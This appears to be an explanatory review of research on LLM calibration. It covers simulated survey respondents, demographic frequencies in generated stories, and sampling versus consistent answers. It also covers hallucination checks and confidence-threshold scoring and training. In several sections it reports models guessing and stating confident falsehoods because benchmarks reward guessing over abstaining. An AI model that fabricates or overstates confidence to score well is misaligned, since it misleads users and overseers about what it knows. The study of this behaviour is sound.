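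If a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, researchers can instead ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Even 100 calls give a share only to within about 10 percentage points, so large surveys are expensive. The cheapest method is to ask the model to state the percentage. These methods can give different results, since a model may describe a distribution that it can't sample from.

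Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared these ways of expressing a distribution in an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). Distributional alignment means that a model's answers match the distribution of views in a group. The benchmark also varied the subject of the questions and how the prompt described the group. Models described a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated them.

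Plečko and colleagues tested models on facts about the US population, such as income, illness and political views, using ten national datasets. They scored each model by its L1 distance from the real distribution, which is twice the total variation distance. If D is the model's distance and D₀ is the distance of a guess that requires no knowledge of the question, the score is

100 × (1 − D/D₀),

with a minimum of zero. For yes-or-no questions that combine several characteristics, D₀ comes from an even split or from always giving the answer that is more common overall, whichever is closer to the truth. Suppose that 20% of a group would answer yes and a model gives 35%. Its L1 distance is 0.30, while always answering no has a distance of 0.40, so the model scores 25.

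For questions about one characteristic, such as age, the best average scores were 22 from token probabilities and 41 from stated probabilities. For questions combining two to five characteristics, the best scores fell to 17 and 33. On the tasks used to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a program that gave the overall national rate for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues conclude that every model would score close to zero if that program were the baseline. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, therefore captured little about how groups differ. Giving GPT-4.1 access to web search didn't help on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

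A simulation can match the national total even if it has far too little variety within each group. Suppose 60% of one group agrees with a statement and 40% of another group of equal size does. If every simulated person gives the most common answer in their group, everyone in the first group agrees and nobody in the second does. The total is still 50%, as in the real population, but the difference between the groups is 100 percentage points instead of 20. Jang and colleagues' simulated respondents showed some of this lack of variety within groups.

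Matching the answers to each question separately doesn't guarantee realistic simulated people either. Suppose half of a population supports two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that draws the two answers independently will get both totals right, but half of its simulated people will support only one policy, which no one in the real population does. Plečko and colleagues therefore treat the joint distribution of several characteristics as a more demanding test than the distribution of each one.

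The choice of distance can also change the verdict. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to a security survey with those of human experts. The match looked close when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence but poor for most models when measured by the chi-square statistic, which gives much more weight to errors in rare answers. Here is an invented example with 100 respondents and three possible answers:

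| Answers | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 60, 38, 2 | – | – | – |
| Simulation A: 50, 48, 2 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 4.3 |
| Simulation B: 50, 38, 12 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 51.7 |

Both simulations misplace ten answers, but simulation B makes a rare opinion six times as common as it should be. Simulation B's Jensen–Shannon divergence is still only about 3% of the maximum, so a researcher who relied on that score could miss the error. A chi-square test would detect it. Detecting such errors matters because, as *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns, synthetic responses may distort minority views.

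Researchers have also begun to train models for this task. *AlignSurvey* (2025) provides more than 44,000 interviews and 400,000 survey records for training and testing. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that trained models could match human answers and that the improvement extended to new questions in the same domain. Whether it extended to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the original ones, and some models lost creative ability. A model trained to simulate one survey may therefore need fresh human data before it can reliably simulate another.

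### Which frequencies to match

The studies of occupations disagree about what counts as a good result. Van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues compare models with labour statistics, but neither group thinks models should necessarily match them. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) treats equal numbers of men and women as success. With that study's method, a Claude model wrote 12 stories about women and 12 about men for each of 21 occupations out of 25. If 12 of 24 stories about nurses were about men, the result would fully meet this standard, but the share of men would be about four times that in the labour statistics.

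The case for matching present frequencies is that someone who reads hundreds of generated stories about nurses will form an impression of who nurses are, and a model that matches the workforce won't mislead them. Accuracy matters even more to a hospital that uses simulated staff to plan how many uniforms to order in each size. But van der Linden and colleagues point out that labour statistics reflect past inequality, and that repeating them can make inequality seem natural. This objection is weak for the hospital's simulation but much stronger for a set of children's books.

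A user's local population may be a better target than the nation. If men are 4% of nurses in half of a country's hospitals and 20% in the other half, the national figure of 12% is wrong for every hospital. Gadhia and colleagues caution that the balance of men and women in an occupation can vary greatly between countries, so a model that matches US statistics could mislead users elsewhere. To match local frequencies, however, a model needs both the user's location and the local figures. Plečko and colleagues' results suggest that models are less accurate about narrowly defined groups than about broad ones.

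Supporters of equal representation can reply that fiction doesn't have to match real-world proportions. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research showing that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine entering it, and that role models who defy stereotypes increase motivation. Raising the share of men among nurses in stories from 12% to 50% would give boys about four times as many examples, though it could also leave readers with a false idea of the workforce. The shares also depend on which groups the developer counts, since two groups would get 50% each and four would get 25%. Variety can also conflict with facts that a request implies, as when Google's image generator depicted people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

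Following the user's request avoids imposing one answer on every use. The same person may want realistic patient records for one task and a balanced cast of textbook characters for another, and only that person knows which one a task needs. Van der Linden and colleagues call for ways of evaluating models that make such choices explicit and adjustable. But most requests don't specify any frequencies. Someone who wants one story about a nurse has little reason to think about the share of men in a million such stories, so the developer's default decides it. Any frequencies the user specifies should therefore take priority, but developers also need to say what their models do when the user specifies none.

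Calculating how far a model's frequencies are from the right ones requires choosing a target. Suppose 30% of nurses at a user's local hospital are men, and the user asks for stories about a ward where all the nurses are women. The table gives the total variation distance of three models from each possible target.

| Target | Model with no men | Model with 12% men | Model with 50% men |
|---|---|---|---|
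| National workforce (12% men) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Local hospital (30% men) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Equal representation (50% men) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| User's request (no men) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Each model matches exactly one of the four targets. Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, the model with 50% men is calibrated to all four, as any uniform model is. For the other two models, miscalibration equals the distance in the table, so the model with 12% men is calibrated only to the target it matches.

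## Sampling from beliefs against giving one honest answer

Whether a model should sample also depends on the user's request. A factual question has one right answer, so a model that samples in proportion to its probabilities will sometimes give an answer that is probably false.

Suppose many users ask which of two towns a minor composer was born in, and the model gives town A a probability of 70% and town B 30%. If it samples in proportion, it names B to about three users in ten. Suppose also that its confidence is calibrated, so that over many such questions the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. A sampled answer is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, which is 12 percentage points worse than always giving the likelier answer. Two users also have a 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, chance of getting different answers. By this argument, a model shouldn't sample when it answers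 questions of fact.

Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching. When one of two outcomes occurs 60% of the time, people in experiments often predict it on about 60% of trials. They are then right 52% of the time, compared with 60% if they always predicted the more common outcome. If the likelier of two answers has probability p, matching lowers accuracy by (2p − 1)(1 − p) compared with always giving that answer. The loss is at most 12.5 percentage points, and it is zero when p is 50% or 100%.

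Sampling can reduce accuracy much more when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model gives one birthday a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over the remaining 364 dates. Sampling is right only about 1.2% of the time, compared with 10% for always giving the most likely date.

Matching makes more sense when each choice provides information for later ones. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, a decision-maker picks each action with the probability that it is the best. A doctor who splits patients between two uncertain treatments this way learns which works better. A model that names B to some users usually gains no information from doing so.

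Sampling also spreads risk. If the model always names A, there is a 30% chance that every user gets the wrong town. If it samples instead, about 30% of users get the right town even when the truth is B. This could matter if a unanimous error would be much worse than scattered ones, as when many engineers rely on the same figure. But each user is less likely to get the right answer than if the model always named A.

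### Whether a sample is an assertion

The argument assumes that each sample is an assertion, which is reasonable for an answer to a factual question because the user will take it as a claim. The assumption is wrong for a line of dialogue in a story or an answer from a simulated survey respondent, who should be mistaken as often as real people are. Kalai and colleagues likewise exempt fiction when they write that post-training should stop models from stating confident falsehoods.

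The argument also assumes that the model's probabilities measure how likely each answer is to be true, but a base model's probabilities may only reflect how often people write each answer. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) note in *Truthful AI* that GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If 70% of texts on a subject repeat a myth and 30% correct it, a model that matches those texts will give the myth to 70% of users, while one that always gives the more common answer will give it to all of them.

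### Honesty and truthfulness

Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system states only what is true, while an honest system states only what it believes. Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes.

If we treat the model's probabilities as its beliefs, naming B is dishonest, because the model rates B as probably false. Naming A is harder to judge, because 70% confidence may not be enough to count as belief.

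A model can give different users different answers without being dishonest, just as a person can honestly change an answer after learning something new. But if it gives two users different birthplaces for the same composer, at least one of the answers is false. Consistency doesn't guarantee truth either, since a model that always gives the same birthplace may be wrong every time.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because it doesn't depend on what "belief" means for a machine. They also worry that a system that developers reward for stating a falsehood could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. Since no system can be perfectly truthful, they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that current AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

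Under this standard, whether the model may name a composer depends on how much risk of falsehood is acceptable. If the limit is 50%, the model may name A, which is 30% likely to be false, but not B, which is 70% likely to be false. If the limit is 20%, it may not state either without qualification. Evans and colleagues define a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, so a falsehood that comes from random sampling is not a lie in their sense, though it could still be negligent.

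If the model always names A, the user can't tell whether it is 70% or 99% sure. Sampling reveals this uncertainty only to a user who asks several times and compares the replies, because each answer sounds confident by itself.

### Stating the doubt

A model can put its uncertainty into words. If it replies that a composer was probably born in A but possibly in B, every user gets the same answer and learns that it may be wrong. It can also give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "Sometime in autumn" is a better answer than a date when the person answering knows only the season.

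Exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Users may also ignore warnings. Even accurate statements of confidence don't make the answers reliable. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is perfectly calibrated because it always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence.

A developer who wants one consistent answer could set the temperature to zero, but choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. The developer could instead generate several answers, group them by meaning and return the most common one. In the 70/30 case, the most common of five answers is A about 84% of the time, which raises accuracy from 58% to about 63%. With 25 answers, the most common is A about 98% of the time, and accuracy is just over 69%.

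Sampling is still the right choice when the user wants a random draw, a simulation or variety. For example, a parent who asks for baby names wants a range of suggestions, and a name can't be true or false.

### Disagreement as a sign of fabrication

If a model always gives the same answer, users and developers lose a useful warning that it may be wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the disagreement alone showed that at least two were wrong. Several methods for detecting hallucinations rely on such disagreement.

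Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the share of questions that each model got right and wrong, with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one rounded score from another, so they may be off by about a point.

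| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models, but only a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers for every model.

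The check works best when a model has almost no information. If a model picks birthdays at random, two answers agree once in 365 attempts, so the software nearly always abstains. In the 70/30 case, two answers agree 58% of the time. When they agree, the answer is right about 64% of the time, only slightly better than a single sample.

Comparing two answers can't reveal a fabrication if the model always gives its most likely answer, because the answers will always agree. A model that gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone it knows nothing about would pass this check every time. Post-training that makes a model's replies less varied could therefore make its fabrications harder to detect. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling several answers internally and showing the user one, or none if the answers disagree.

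### Grading that rewards guessing

The consistency check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under this rule, since any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. On the composer question, naming A scores 0.70 points on average, sampling scores 0.58 and abstaining scores 0.

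Scoring models by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The more accurate model, o4-mini, made almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common such grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

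The survey is good evidence of how these leaderboards graded models, but it can't measure how much the grading contributes to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, algorithms and models partly by these scores. There are exceptions outside the ten. HELM, the source of one of the leaderboards, has other tests in which "I don't know" is the correct answer, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

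### Answering only above a stated confidence

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold t. They call this behavioural calibration. It concerns what the model does, so the model never has to state a probability.

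At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Naming A then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should withhold it. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would make the 70% answer worth giving, and one of its sentences reverses the rule for abstaining. Its formula is correct, and the 2026 version gives the penalty as 3.

The table shows the expected score on the composer question at four thresholds.

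| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Always name A | Sample A or B | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 | −3.20 | 0 |

Sampling is never the best choice. Depending on the threshold, the model should either answer A to every user or tell every user that it doesn't know, so the rule also makes its replies consistent.

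Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should apply this to existing benchmarks because separate tests of hallucination rarely influence leaderboards. One model can adjust to a stated penalty and do best whatever its size, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model would win at some sizes and lose to a bolder one at others.

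An auditor can test for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. Unlike a full test of generative calibration, this doesn't require adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would change which methods look good by repeating the SimpleQA experiment with the scoring rule in each prompt. When the two answers disagreed and there was no penalty, the software picked the better one instead of abstaining. The check now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

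But stating the penalty didn't make the models well calibrated. Although they abstained more at higher thresholds, without the check all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Objections to confidence targets

Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that follows stated penalties on a test might therefore still guess in ordinary conversation, where it would have to work out the stakes for itself. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually less harmful than inventing a lift's weight limit.

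Models may already have a confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities and found that, with no stated threshold, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, so at 70% confidence the model would answer some users and abstain for others. Users would still get inconsistent responses, but these would be A or "I don't know" instead of A or B.

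Scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also ignores the size of an error and the value of a hedged answer. A historian who can check the parish records in A would rather hear "probably A" than "I don't know", because it gives them a place to start looking.

A model can also meet an accuracy target while making bad guesses. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 99% confidence and another 50 with 40% confidence. If its confidence is calibrated, about 79% of its answers are right, so it meets a 75% target even though it should have abstained on the last 50 questions. The penalty would expose those guesses, since each has an expected score of −1.4.

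Another objection is that a penalty gives a model an incentive to act on its estimate of its own reliability but doesn't make that estimate accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a threshold t of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. A model that wrongly estimates its chance of being right at 95% will still answer.

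### Training models to follow a target

Researchers have begun to train models with rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its models made fewer false statements on hard mathematics problems as the threshold rose. With a threshold of zero, they were about as accurate as a model trained only to answer correctly.

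It was less clear whether one model could learn to follow any threshold stated in its prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty and argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle them all. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model on many thresholds, but its rate of false answers hardly changed with the threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced this failure to the training algorithm. It generates a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight replies are right. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses 3 at a threshold of 75% or 9 at a threshold of 90%. But after the division, each wrong answer gets a training signal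 of −1.73 in both cases, so the model can't learn that errors matter more at 90%.

He and colleagues therefore removed the division, which changes the two signals to −3 and −7.5. But the penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few errors at high thresholds can dominate training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change which answers have a positive expected score. Setting b to 1 gives the rule with rewards of 1 − t and −t, but a model trained with that rule throughout failed to distinguish the thresholds.

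With the new method, a single model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It was still overconfident by about nine points at the 90% target. When He and colleagues set the target to zero, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be right. So one model can learn to follow different targets, at least approximately, with little loss of accuracy.

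On difficult competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, but abstention isn't always so selective. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, examined questions that a model sometimes answered with "I don't know". For some of these questions, more than half of the model's other replies were right, and for a few, nearly all were.

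He and colleagues' method did worst on obscure facts. A version with 30 billion parameters met its targets almost perfectly when they pooled all eight benchmarks, but on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 points. When it had to answer every question on that test, it got 8.3% right. A model that ignored the target and was always right 8.3% of the time would have fallen short by 37.5 points, so choosing which questions to answer hardly improved the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy. It gave fewer wrong answers than a model trained only to be right, but mainly because it answered fewer questions. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such tests come mostly from missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for telling which questions it can answer.
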